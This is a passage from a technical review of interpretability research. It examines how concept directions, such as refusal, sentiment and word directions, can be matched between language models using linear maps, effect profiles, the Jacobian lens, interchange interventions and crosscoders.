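A direction along a single axis has a coverage of 9/10, or 0.9, when the variation along that axis is nine times the penalty, and 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, when the variation is one tenth of the penalty. Rescaling restores the direction's length in both cases, but in the second case the noise in the map is about ten times larger relative to the direction.

The map also turns a direction with equal components along both axes. It shrinks (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.09), which is 39 degrees away from the original direction. The coverage of (1, 1) is 0.64.

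Proposition 1 of Armstrong and colleagues limits the resulting error. It assumes that h_B = G h_A + b, plus random noise, holds for some matrix G on both the map's texts and the concept's contrast texts. If δ is the source direction, the expected native direction is Gδ. The angle θ between it and the expected carried direction then satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖G‖ |δ| / |Gδ|,

where ‖G‖ is the largest factor by which G lengthens any vector. The number κ is at least 1, and it is large if G shrinks the concept's direction much more than others.

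On every axis, the fractions that the map keeps and loses add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. The lost part of δ therefore has a length of at most |δ|√(1 − c²), and G multiplies that length by at most ‖G‖. Dividing by the length of the native direction gives the bound.

The general map had a mean coverage of 0.88 for refusal, and adding harmful and harmless instructions raised it to 0.995. If κ were 1, the angle would be at most 28 degrees at the first value and 6 degrees at the second. Across all pairs and maps, refusal directions with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered an average of 99% of the native effect, while those with a coverage below 0.8 recovered an average of 4%.

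Coverage depends on the kind of text as well as its topic. The general map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, even though the general questions included 600 from ARC. The probe reads a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map's data contained only questions. Chen and colleagues found that directions for languages common in web text transferred better than those for rarer languages, which coverage may also help explain.

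A failed transfer with low coverage is therefore weak evidence that the target model lacks the concept. High coverage does not establish a correspondence, because the coverage score hardly depends on the target model and the proposition assumes the linear relation that a transfer experiment is meant to test. With the general map, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would transfer refusal well (rank correlation −0.05).

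### Whether the map creates the match

Armstrong and colleagues got their best results from maps fitted partly on harmful and harmless instructions, which seems to violate the premise that the map does not use the concept. As with the maps Huang and colleagues fitted on a concept's own texts, a map that fits both groups of instructions well must send the difference between their means in one model close to the same difference in the other. A recovery near 100% would then follow from the quality of the fit and would not be further evidence that the concepts correspond.

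Armstrong and colleagues guarded against the simplest version of this problem by using separate prompts for each step. For each kind of instruction, they used 128 prompts to define the direction, up to 256 to fit the map and 64 to test the result. The map could not have memorised the averages that define the direction, so it must capture a relation that holds for new prompts. With only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovery averaged 102%, although the weakest of 500 runs reached 44%.

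Testing on held-out prompts does not fully answer the objection, because new prompts can contain the same confound. In the earlier example, all true statements in the dataset have an encyclopaedic tone and all false ones have a casual tone. If the source model represents only truth and the target model represents only tone, a map fitted on these statements sends the truth direction to the tone direction, and it works equally well on held-out statements from the same dataset.

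The map's prompts had no labels, but they already formed two groups, 256 harmful instructions and 256 harmless ones. Choosing prompts by category is all the supervision a refusal direction needs, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. A direction built in the target model from 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the carried direction in the same runs. The transfer of refusal is evidence that both models separate the same two groups of prompts along directions that affect refusal. It is weaker evidence for Armstrong and colleagues' interpretation, that the models have a corresponding mechanism.

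For this reason, the general map's 54% may be stronger evidence of correspondence than the 102%. The researchers did not select its questions to separate harmful from harmless requests, and the control directions recovered at most 1%. Even so, a general map can produce a false match. If truth and tone correlate at 0.3 in ordinary text and vary equally, the map sends the truth direction to 0.3 times the tone direction. Rescaling the result to length 1 then hides the weak correlation. Testing the carried direction on true statements in a casual tone would reveal the error.

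The answer-scoring probe is less vulnerable to the objection about groups, because its map used right and wrong answers together, without labels. Armstrong and colleagues also built a probe from the main axis of variation among the same unlabelled answers in the target model. On ARC, that probe's recovery was −14%, compared with 88% for the carried probe, so the source model's labels added information that was not obvious from the target's states. On TruthfulQA, the main axis alone recovered 86%, so the carried probe's 98% is weaker evidence of this.

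A successful probe transfer shows that a concept can be detected in another model, but not that the model uses it to produce its answers. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were 66% accurate, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information those probes used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

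Murphy and Brostow come closer to satisfying the premise about the map. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with the first set. Across 56 pairs of language models, the carried direction's effects on other words correlated with the native direction's effects at 0.72 to 0.78 on average, depending on the layer. Maps fitted on shuffled word pairs gave correlations of 0 or below. The fitting words could still include "puppy" when the test word was "dog", so the map may have relied on closely related concepts.

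### Transfer between networks that use different information

Research on image classifiers shows that a successful map can be misleading. In model stitching, researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a trainable linear layer. Many researchers have taken good performance by the combined network as a sign that the two networks represent similar information. *Model Stitching* (2023) unexpectedly found that stitching can succeed between layers at very different depths.

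Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which the networks could not be using the same information. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. Using only the colour patches and their labels, they trained a linear layer to connect the first network to the second. The combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy.

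Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with random samples scattered around ten random vectors, one for each class. A linear layer could connect these samples to the digit network with no loss of accuracy, and the same method worked with several later layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell as the clusters became harder to separate. Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching can succeed largely because both sets of states form well-separated groups, even if different properties of the input define those groups.

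In the language-model experiments, by contrast, the researchers fitted the maps to predict hidden states without using task labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares this approach, direct matching, with fitting a stitch using task labels. But direct matching does not remove the problem. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compared a network that recognised ordinary images with one that relied on coloured pixels added to reveal each image's class. Every fitting method they tried, including direct matching, gave high similarity in the deep layers.

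Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the source network represents the noise and the image almost identically. They fit the map using the adjusted noise and the target network's responses to it, then evaluate the map on ordinary images. If both networks rely on the same information, the target should also respond to the adjusted noise much as it does to the image. For the network that relied on coloured pixels, measured similarity in the deep layers fell to chance level.

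So far, this test covers only image classifiers. Text is harder to adjust gradually because it consists of separate tokens, but researchers could search for pairs of prompts that the source model represents almost identically. If the target's native direction scores the two prompts very differently, the target is using information that the source's hidden state lacks. In that case, the native and carried directions are not the same feature, even if the carried one steers well.

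## Matching directions by their causal effects on outputs

Researchers can also compare directions without fitting a map between the models. They steer each model along its own direction and record how the output score of each word in a shared set changes. These changes form the direction's effect profile, and two directions match under this criterion if their effect profiles agree.

### Computing an effect profile

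Suppose a researcher steers models A and B towards positive sentiment on the same prompts and averages the change in each word's score.

| Word | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| lovely | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| table | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| awful | −1.8 | −2.5 |

The two models rank the words in the same order except for "great" and "lovely", so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

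Similarity profiles can differ when two models hold the same information at different scales. Effect profiles avoid this weakness. If B's later layers undo the difference in scale, a push along the stretched direction in B changes every word's score exactly as the original push does in A.

Part of a profile may have nothing to do with the concept. For example, if steering strongly in any direction makes a model less certain, rare words will become more likely relative to common ones, and unrelated directions in two models will have similar profiles. To remove this part, Murphy and Brostow steer each model along many directions and put the changes in a table with a row for each direction and a column for each word. They subtract the row and column averages from each entry, then add back the overall average, which leaves the effect specific to that direction and word.

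### Comparable strengths and common words

When a push is strong, its effect is no longer proportional to its strength, so the order of the words can depend on the strength chosen. The researcher therefore needs a similar strength in both models, and the usual way to get it is to scale the push to the typical size of the hidden states. Scherbakov and colleagues give the direction length 1 and multiply it by αn̄, where n̄ is the average length of the hidden state in the model's unsteered answers and α is 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5.

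The scale depends heavily on which tokens this average includes. In a multilingual experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over all prompt tokens instead, including the first, which made the scale 10 to 16 times as large. At α = 0.25 and above, steering expressed only one of the 20 concepts tested, "uses first-person", and did so by repeating "I". Murphy and Brostow use the median length, which a few very long states barely affect.

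Pushes of equal relative length can disturb a model by different amounts. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how the feed-forward part of each block in Qwen3-8B responds to a small push. At block 10, it cancelled about 34% of a push along a typical random direction, but 19% of a push along a typical concept direction. The alternative is to scale each direction until it changes next-token probabilities on neutral text by a fixed amount, as Luo and colleagues did within one model. This takes more computation, but probabilities mean the same thing in every model.

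Tokenisers limit which words a profile can include. If one model has a single token for "carburetor" and another splits it into three, the word has no single score in the second model. Murphy and Brostow started from the 40,000 most frequent English words and kept the 13,369 that were dictionary words of at least four letters, were not function words, and were single tokens in all five of their model families.

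This selection suits directions for objects and qualities better than directions for behaviours. A refusal often opens with "I", which is too short to qualify. And if one model refuses with "Sorry" and another with "Unfortunately", their refusal directions could have the same function but different effect profiles.

### Reading a direction's words without steering

The quickest way to find the words that a direction promotes is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues used it to produce the lists of promoted words described earlier. The 2.8% overlap between models is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 typically share about one word. For "instant gratification", the directions in all three models promoted "immedi", but Qwen's also promoted "hurry" and Gemma's also promoted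 "cepat", Indonesian for "fast".

This small overlap is weak evidence that the directions have different effects, because the logit lens skips the layers between the direction and the output. The lists for Qwen come from layer 21 of 36. Scherbakov and colleagues found that Qwen's middle feed-forward layers suppress the words associated with a concept, and that feed-forward layers promote them again only from block 24. When they steered Qwen at α = 0.5, the words most typical of a concept's stories rose from 1.87% to 3.99% of its output, and they increased for all 20 concepts tested. The team did not compare these steered words between models.

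The Jacobian lens takes the skipped layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output of a function per small change in each input. Here the input is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token position p, and the output is the final hidden state at that position or a later one, p′. In Murphy and Brostow's version, the lens adds up the effects on all these positions and averages over texts and starting positions:

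J = average of Σ ∂h_final(p′)/∂h_ℓ(p), summed over p′ ≥ p.

A word with output vector u has the lens vector v = Jᵀu. Among small pushes of a given length at layer ℓ, a push along v raises the word's score the most on average.

Suppose a model of width two has J = [1, 2; 0, 1] and the output vector for "great" is u = (1, 0). A push δ = (0, 1) changes the final state by Jδ = (2, 1), which raises the score of "great" by 2. The lens vector is Jᵀu = (1, 2), and its inner product with δ is also 2. The logit lens would predict a change of u·δ = 0, because it compares the push directly with the output vector and leaves out the layers in between.

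For small pushes, the effect profile of any direction δ is therefore the list of inner products v·δ over the shared words. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses these inner products to rank the words that a direction promotes. A researcher can compute these lists for two models of any widths and correlate them.

The main weakness of the lens is that it averages over contexts. If a push raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is 0, although the push always has an effect. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe the general case. They show that the length of the average response to a push is the product of three numbers:

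‖Jδ‖ = (average size of the response) × (consistency across token positions) × (consistency across contexts).

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1, so the lens favours directions that have the same effect in every context. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed this in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they could control how often context reversed a token's meaning. A concept whose effect depends on context, such as sarcasm, could have a weak effect profile under the lens even if the model uses it constantly.

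Murphy and Brostow point out that the average is still the right way to predict the average effect of a small push added at every position. They tested how well it predicts the effects of larger pushes in 19 language models. In 18 of them, a mid-depth push along a word's lens vector, with a length equal to that of the median hidden state, made that word the most likely next token for 92% to 100% of the words tested. The lens's predictions for the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the lens works best within a certain range of layers and mostly describes concepts that are single tokens.

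### How well effects agree across language models

Murphy and Brostow computed lens vectors for 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Within each model, they subtracted the average vector from the lens vectors of 1,456 words, then took the cosine between each pair. A high cosine between "dog" and "puppy" means that pushing the model towards one word also pushes it towards the other. They compared the resulting tables of cosines across families using a version of centered kernel alignment that gives unrelated tables an average score of 0 and proportional tables a score of 1.

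The average score over 207 pairs of models rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 at 87% of the models' depth. Shuffling the words gave 0.002. As fairer baselines, the output vectors alone scored 0.64, and ten models with trained output vectors but random blocks scored 0.57. The trained layers therefore add to the agreement, though most of it would exist without them. In the earliest layers, the lens vectors agree less than the output vectors do.

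How often words occur together explains little of the result. When Murphy and Brostow removed from each table what they could predict from co-occurrence counts and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors computed from such counts, the score fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

The next experiment runs the transfer test described in the previous section on 17 of the models. The table compares the rotation with other maps by giving, for each, the correlation between the effects of the carried vector and those of the target's own vector on 2,499 other words.

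| Map or comparison | Mid-depth (53%) | Late (87%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after whitening each model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between output vectors only | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The rotation achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation at both depths. Whitening closed most of the gap, so the linear map's advantage came mainly from rescaling axes. At mid-depth, the rotation was slightly better than the linear map at promoting the intended word, making it the most likely word in 95.5% of tests compared with 91.7%. The target's own vector did so in 98.2%.

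These correlations do not measure whether two models' own directions have matching effect profiles, because both pushes take place inside the target, where the same later layers process them. Two nearby vectors will therefore have similar effects. Murphy and Brostow also made the comparison the criterion requires, steering each model along its own vector for a word. Over 115 pairs of models from different families, the effect profiles had an average rank correlation of only 0.44 to 0.45 (their appendix gives 0.44 to 0.51).

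A rough calculation accounts for the low figure. The cosines between lens vectors correlate at about 0.76 across models, and each model's measured effects correlate at about 0.70 with its lens's predictions. If the prediction errors in the two models were unrelated, the measured profiles should correlate at about 0.70 × 0.76 × 0.70, or 0.37. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from large pushes departing from the linear prediction, and less from differences in what the vectors represent. Steering one model on two separate sets of prompts would show how much of the disagreement is measurement noise.

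Steering each model with words' average hidden states gave more similar effects than steering with their lens vectors, and the effect profiles agreed at 0.62 to 0.68. Mean differences also come from average hidden states, so directions for concepts such as honesty might agree about as well, but this experiment covered only single words. In a smaller test, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the average hidden states of 6,000 words and used it to transfer seven character-trait directions between four chat models. On average, the transferred directions had 57% of the effect of the target model's own directions.

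Directions can transfer between language and vision models. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Adding the result to a photograph's internal representation made Qwen3-VL report an elephant instead of a dog. Over 24 such pairs of objects and four source models, this worked in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. In image classifiers trained without text, a rotated vector had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector.

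Similar hidden states do not guarantee similar effects on outputs. Murphy and Brostow also tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from images without labels, after adding a simple classifier to each. The vision models' hidden states resembled those of language models, but their lens vectors agreed less with the language models' lens vectors than lens vectors from versions with random blocks did.

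### Swapping internal values between runs

Steering tests whether pushing the hidden state along a direction has the expected effect, but the push may produce a state that no text produces. An interchange intervention instead replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from another run, so the model computed the inserted value. Suppose a model's sentiment direction is w = (1, 0), and its state is (1, 1) on a negative review and (3, −1) on a positive one. Replacing the negative review's component along w with the positive review's gives (3, 1). If w represents sentiment, the model should now treat the negative review as positive but otherwise treat it the same.

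The theory of causal abstraction uses such swaps to test how a network works. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. If the assignment is right, swapping that part should change the network's output exactly as changing the variable changes the algorithm's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used this method to test whether language networks compute the logical relation between two phrases and use it in their answers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output.

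*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the hidden state to isolate a variable that may not correspond to particular coordinates. The paper reports a perfect match, found with this method, between part of a network and a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

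*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extended the method to swaps between two models. Each model gets its own rotation, which moves the relevant information into the first k coordinates. The swap replaces these coordinates in model B's rotated state with those from model A, then rotates the result back. Only the k coordinates have to correspond, so the models can have different widths. Grant trains both rotations on swaps in each direction and within each model, and reports the accuracy of the worst swap direction.

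For a single concept direction, k is 1 and the swap has a simple form. If w_A and w_B are the two directions, each of length 1, the new state in B is

h_B + (c w_A·h_A − w_B·h_B) w_B,

where c converts A's scale to B's. Suppose A scores typical negative and positive reviews at 1 and 3, and B scores them at 10 and 30, so c is 10. Inserting A's score for a positive review into B's run on a negative one replaces 10 with 30. With both directions fixed in advance, the researcher has only c to fit. It would be hard for such a swap to work by accident on many texts with intermediate scores.

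Grant mostly tested small networks trained to count. Each network received some symbols and had to produce the same number of responses. Swaps worked well between recurrent networks, which store the count in their hidden state, but badly between recurrent networks and transformers. Earlier research had shown that the transformers recount at every step, so changing one stored state should not change their answer. The recurrent networks and transformers nevertheless scored high on two measures of representational similarity.

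Swaps are a stricter test than the model stitching described in the previous section. Stitching replaces the entire state, so the map needs to find only one workable state for each answer. In a swap, the inserted part must also work with whatever the target has in its other dimensions. In Grant's experiments, stitching succeeded almost perfectly with two dimensions, whereas swaps needed about four.

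The only pretrained language models in Grant's study were versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps between two toxic versions were more accurate than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. Because fine-tuning mostly leaves the axes in place, this is a much easier case than swapping between models from separate training runs. Swapping a named concept between separately trained language models of different widths would be the most direct causal test of whether their directions match. Grant's method allows this test, but the study does not include it.

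### Different directions with the same effects

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Venkatesh and Kurapath, raises a general objection to matching directions by their effects. Let J(x) be the Jacobian from the hidden state to the output scores on prompt x. Steering by v changes the scores by about J(x)v. If a vector n satisfies J(x)n = 0, then J(x)(v + n) = J(x)v, so v and v + n have the same effect but point in different directions. Infinitely many vectors would then fit any observed behaviour, and we could not tell from the outputs which of them is the model's direction for the concept.

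The algebra is correct, but the objection holds only if n has no effect on any prompt. A direction with no effect in one context may have a large effect in another. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that n must lie in the null space of J(x), the set of vectors that J(x) sends to zero, for every x. They argue that such vectors exist if all prompts use the same limited set of directions, but they assume that prompts do so without measuring it. The Jacobian lens cannot show that n has no effect on every prompt either, because nonzero effects may cancel in the average.

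Some models ignore a component of the state exactly. In GPT-2, LayerNorm removes the shift along (1, 1, …, 1) mentioned earlier. That is only one dimension, and RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen use, removes none. In these models, the running sum carries a push to the output layer, which scores far more words than the state has entries. The push would have no effect only if the later blocks cancelled it exactly in every context, and nothing in the architecture makes them do so.

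Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the dimensions have no effect, but their method cannot show this. They collected hidden states on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the states barely varied. With one state per prompt, 200 states can vary along at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, regardless of how later layers use the rest. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction with a strong average effect can account for an arbitrarily small share of the variation in hidden states. Scherbakov and colleagues found that Qwen's middle layers shrank random directions, along which states vary little, but did not erase them.

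The steering experiments have a similar problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They steered with each direction, then with the same direction plus a random perpendicular vector, and had classifiers score the output for the trait. Over ten random vectors, the scores differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, and they concluded that the vectors were equivalent.

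Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements of output scores contradict the idea that the added random vectors had no effect. When they gave the perpendicular vector the same length as v, adding it changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as adding v did. The classifiers probably did not detect the change because each one scored a single trait, while the change affected many unrelated words. An effect profile over those words would have distinguished v from the altered vector.

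Venkatesh and Kurapath stress a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector did. This would happen even if nothing were ignored. Replacing v removes its effect and adds the random vector's effect, and if the two effects are perpendicular, the size of the total change is the square root of the sum of their squares. For formality in Llama, v changed the scores by 119 and the perpendicular vector changed them by 64, so the replacement should change them by √(119² + 64²) = 135. The measured change was 137.

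It is also unclear how much v changed the traits. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores against steering strength, but all their numerical comparisons are between v and another vector, not between v and no steering. If v barely changes the formality of the output, then v plus almost any other vector will match it. Their result for sentiment in Llama suggests that v had little effect. They compared v with the main axis of variation among the states, and the two vectors gave similar trait scores although their cosine was −0.54. The sign of an axis is arbitrary, so they could equally have chosen the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. But if v made the text clearly more positive, it would be surprising for a vector pointing largely the other way to do the same.

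The experiments thus do not show that real models have large sets of interchangeable directions, but a weaker form of the objection still holds. Many directions have small effects, and a profile over a limited list of words misses more of them. To first order, 2,499 words can fix at most 2,499 of the 4,096 dimensions of a model like Llama-3.1-8B. At least 1,597 dimensions could then change without affecting any listed word, even if they affect others. A list of all 13,369 shared words has more words than the model has dimensions, so it need not leave any such dimensions.

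A defender of the criterion can count two steering directions as the same if they differ only by a component n that changes no output in any context. Within one model, v and v + n then count as the same intervention. Between models, this definition means comparing effect profiles and ignoring any component that doesn't affect them. In practice, researchers have to state which words and prompts they used and how small an effect they treat as zero.

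This definition works for steering but not for detection. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first coordinate of its hidden state. Steering by (1, 0) then has the same effect on the output as steering by (1, 1). But when the two directions are used as probes, a text with the hidden state (0, 5) scores 0 on the first and 5 on the second.

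## Matching directions by activating texts and steered behaviour

Effect profiles describe a direction through single words, so they are poorly suited to behaviours such as refusal. Researchers can also compare directions by their activating texts or their steered behaviour, both of which people can read for themselves. A direction's activating texts are the passages in a shared corpus that score highest when the direction serves as a probe. Its steered behaviour is the set of traits that appear in a model's writing when someone steers along it. Neither comparison needs a map between the models.

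Researchers should report activating texts and steered behaviour separately, because a direction can have clear activating texts and no clear effect on behaviour. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that responded to texts about Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Steering along it did not change the model's answers in any consistent way.

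### Correlating scores over the same texts

Suppose a sentiment direction scores four texts at 1, 2, 3 and 6 in model A, and its proposed counterpart scores them at 10, 30, 20 and 60 in model B. The activation correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² Σ(b − b̄)²),

where a and b are the scores in the two models and ā and b̄ are their averages. Here it is 130/√(14 × 1,400), or 0.93. Neither the widths of the models nor the scales of their axes affect the result. The corpus does matter, since a truth direction and a tone direction will correlate almost perfectly if truth and tone always go together in it.

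Researchers developed this comparison for features that they had not chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of feature vectors d₁, d₂, … and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of them,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where the weights, or activations, are never negative and only a few are above zero for any one token. People then name each feature by reading its activating texts.

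In a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers used activation correlation to compare such dictionaries. They trained two one-layer transformers on the same data from different random starting points and gave each a dictionary of 4,096 features. For each feature in the first dictionary, they found the most correlated feature in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' individual neurons.

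The activations of one pair of features had a correlation of 0.98, yet the features' direct effects on token scores were negatively correlated. Both features activate on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both predict the full stop that comes next. Their effects on other tokens are tiny and irregular, but these effects make up most of a correlation over the whole vocabulary. The researchers therefore multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next. Agreement on this measure closely followed the activation correlation. Two effect profiles can thus have a low correlation because it includes tokens that neither model would have produced.

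### What counts as a high correlation

When a feature is compared with thousands of candidates, the best match will correlate with it to some extent by chance. A correlation of 1 is an unrealistic target, because even two dictionaries for the same model differ. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured both the chance correlation and the correlation between dictionaries for the same model. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They correlated feature activations over a million tokens, using dictionaries of 24,576 features each.

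| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features of equal sparsity | below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

Retraining the dictionary alone lowers the average correlation by 0.194 from a perfect score. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by only another 0.044. Most of the disagreement between Pythia and Mamba therefore comes from the dictionaries used to compare them. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues also warn against ranking matches by correlation, since a complex feature can have a lower correlation than a simple one and still match its counterpart's meaning just as well.

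Two features with highly correlated activations may still relate differently to other features in their models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested this in eight pairs of models by matching features by activation correlation, then comparing how the feature vectors were arranged in each model. The models in each pair shared a tokenizer because the method correlates activations token by token.

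They first discarded pairs that responded to spaces, punctuation and the like, and pairs whose five most activating tokens shared no keyword. They also discarded cases where several features had the same best match. About 20% of the pairs usually remained. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the remaining features scored 0.70 on a measure that finds the best-correlated linear combinations of the two sets of vectors, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The correlation between the two models' tables of distances, which resembles a comparison of similarity profiles, was only 0.195.

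That is far below the 0.987 that Scherbakov and colleagues found for the profiles of their story-based directions. The two figures may be compatible, because dictionary features tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another. The distances between them differ little, so noise strongly affects their order. The cosines between broad concepts such as warmth and cruelty vary much more. In some other pairs of layers, features with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 scored only 0.03 on the first measure. Activating texts and geometry are therefore separate evidence.

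### Features that split and merge

A dictionary's size affects how finely it divides a concept. In the Transformer Circuits Thread article, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features for the same model had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The largest dictionary had many more. As the dictionary grew, features could split and merge with parts of others, so the divisions did not form a simple tree.

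Splitting lowers the best correlation even if the two models hold the same information. Suppose A's dictionary has one feature that activates equally on every base64 token, while B's has k features that divide those tokens equally between them, with no overlap. If base64 is rare, each of B's features has a correlation of about 1/√k with A's, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. The sum of B's features would have a correlation of 1. If every feature split in two this way, the median would be close to the 0.72 that Anthropic found. The researchers name different splits as one explanation for low correlations, alongside real differences between the models.

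One remedy for splitting is to predict A's feature from several of B's features at once. Lan and colleagues instead discarded many-to-one matches, which splitting would produce. Including these matches lowered their scores slightly, so discarding them did not create the result, but it does exclude concepts that the two dictionaries divide differently.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids separate dictionaries by learning one for both models. Each feature has a single activation for a given text and two vectors, one of each model's width:

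h_A ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ and h_B ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ.

The vectors dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are matched from the start because they share the activation fᵢ. However, the method is biased towards finding matches. Training favours features that help reconstruct both models' states, so even a concept that only one model represents may receive a vector in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. In the 500 most Llama-specific features, the Qwen vector still averaged 11% of the two vectors' combined length.

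To counter this bias, they reserved some features for each model and fixed those features' vectors in the other model at zero. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of states from the models' middle layers, after aligning the two models' tokens. On artificial data with known answers, it recovered more of the concepts unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did. It also mistakenly put more shared concepts in the reserved groups, so a feature's being in one of those groups is poor evidence that the other model has no counterpart.

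Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added an independent test. They fitted a linear map between the models, carried each reserved feature through it, and steered both models. Another language model rated how similar the resulting behaviours were. By this test, Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party did not carry to Llama, and Llama's feature for American exceptionalism did not carry to Qwen. On 30 prompts, steering Llama along its feature steadily raised its rating for American exceptionalism, while Qwen's rating stayed at the lowest value on the scale.

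The coverage results of Armstrong and colleagues show that a poorly fitted map could also cause such a failure. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart of Qwen's feature, not that Llama lacks the concept. The outcome also varies with the training run. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three random seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared with only two.

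### Judging steered text

Comparing steered behaviour requires scores for whole responses, and researchers usually get them from another language model, called a judge. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the judge labelled each response as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. Its labels matched human labels 94% of the time. The third label is necessary because strong steering can make a model repeat a concept's name in broken sentences, and a simple search for the concept would count those responses as successes.

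*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) grades fluency, instruction following and relevance to the concept from 0 to 2 and takes the harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. Qwen's directions steered worse than Gemma's and OLMo's in every domain, but the relations among Qwen's directions matched Gemma's about as fully as OLMo's did. A low judge score may therefore mean that a model is hard to steer rather than that it lacks the concept.

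### Strength and maximum effect

A single score also depends on how hard the researcher pushes. A dose-response curve, borrowed from pharmacology, shows the effect at every strength. A simple form is

E = E_max · α/(α + m),

where α is the steering strength, E_max is the maximum effect and m is the strength that gives half of it. A low m means high potency.

Suppose one direction has a maximum of 80% and m = 3, and another has a maximum of 40% and m = 1. At strength 1, both produce the trait in 20% of responses, so a test at that strength would not distinguish them. At strength 9, the first produces it in 60% of responses and the second in 36%. Below strength 1, the second has the larger effect. The ranking therefore depends on the strength tested as well as on the directions.

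This happens with real models. Lucas Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* compares the effect of the same direction in the same model in ordinary chat and in a tool-using agent. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction that induces refusal had about 10 times as much effect in the agent setting as in chat at one strength, and 0.84 times as much at another. For all the models in the main analysis, the fitted maximum effects were almost equal in the two settings, but the strength needed to reach half the maximum usually differed. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent setting.

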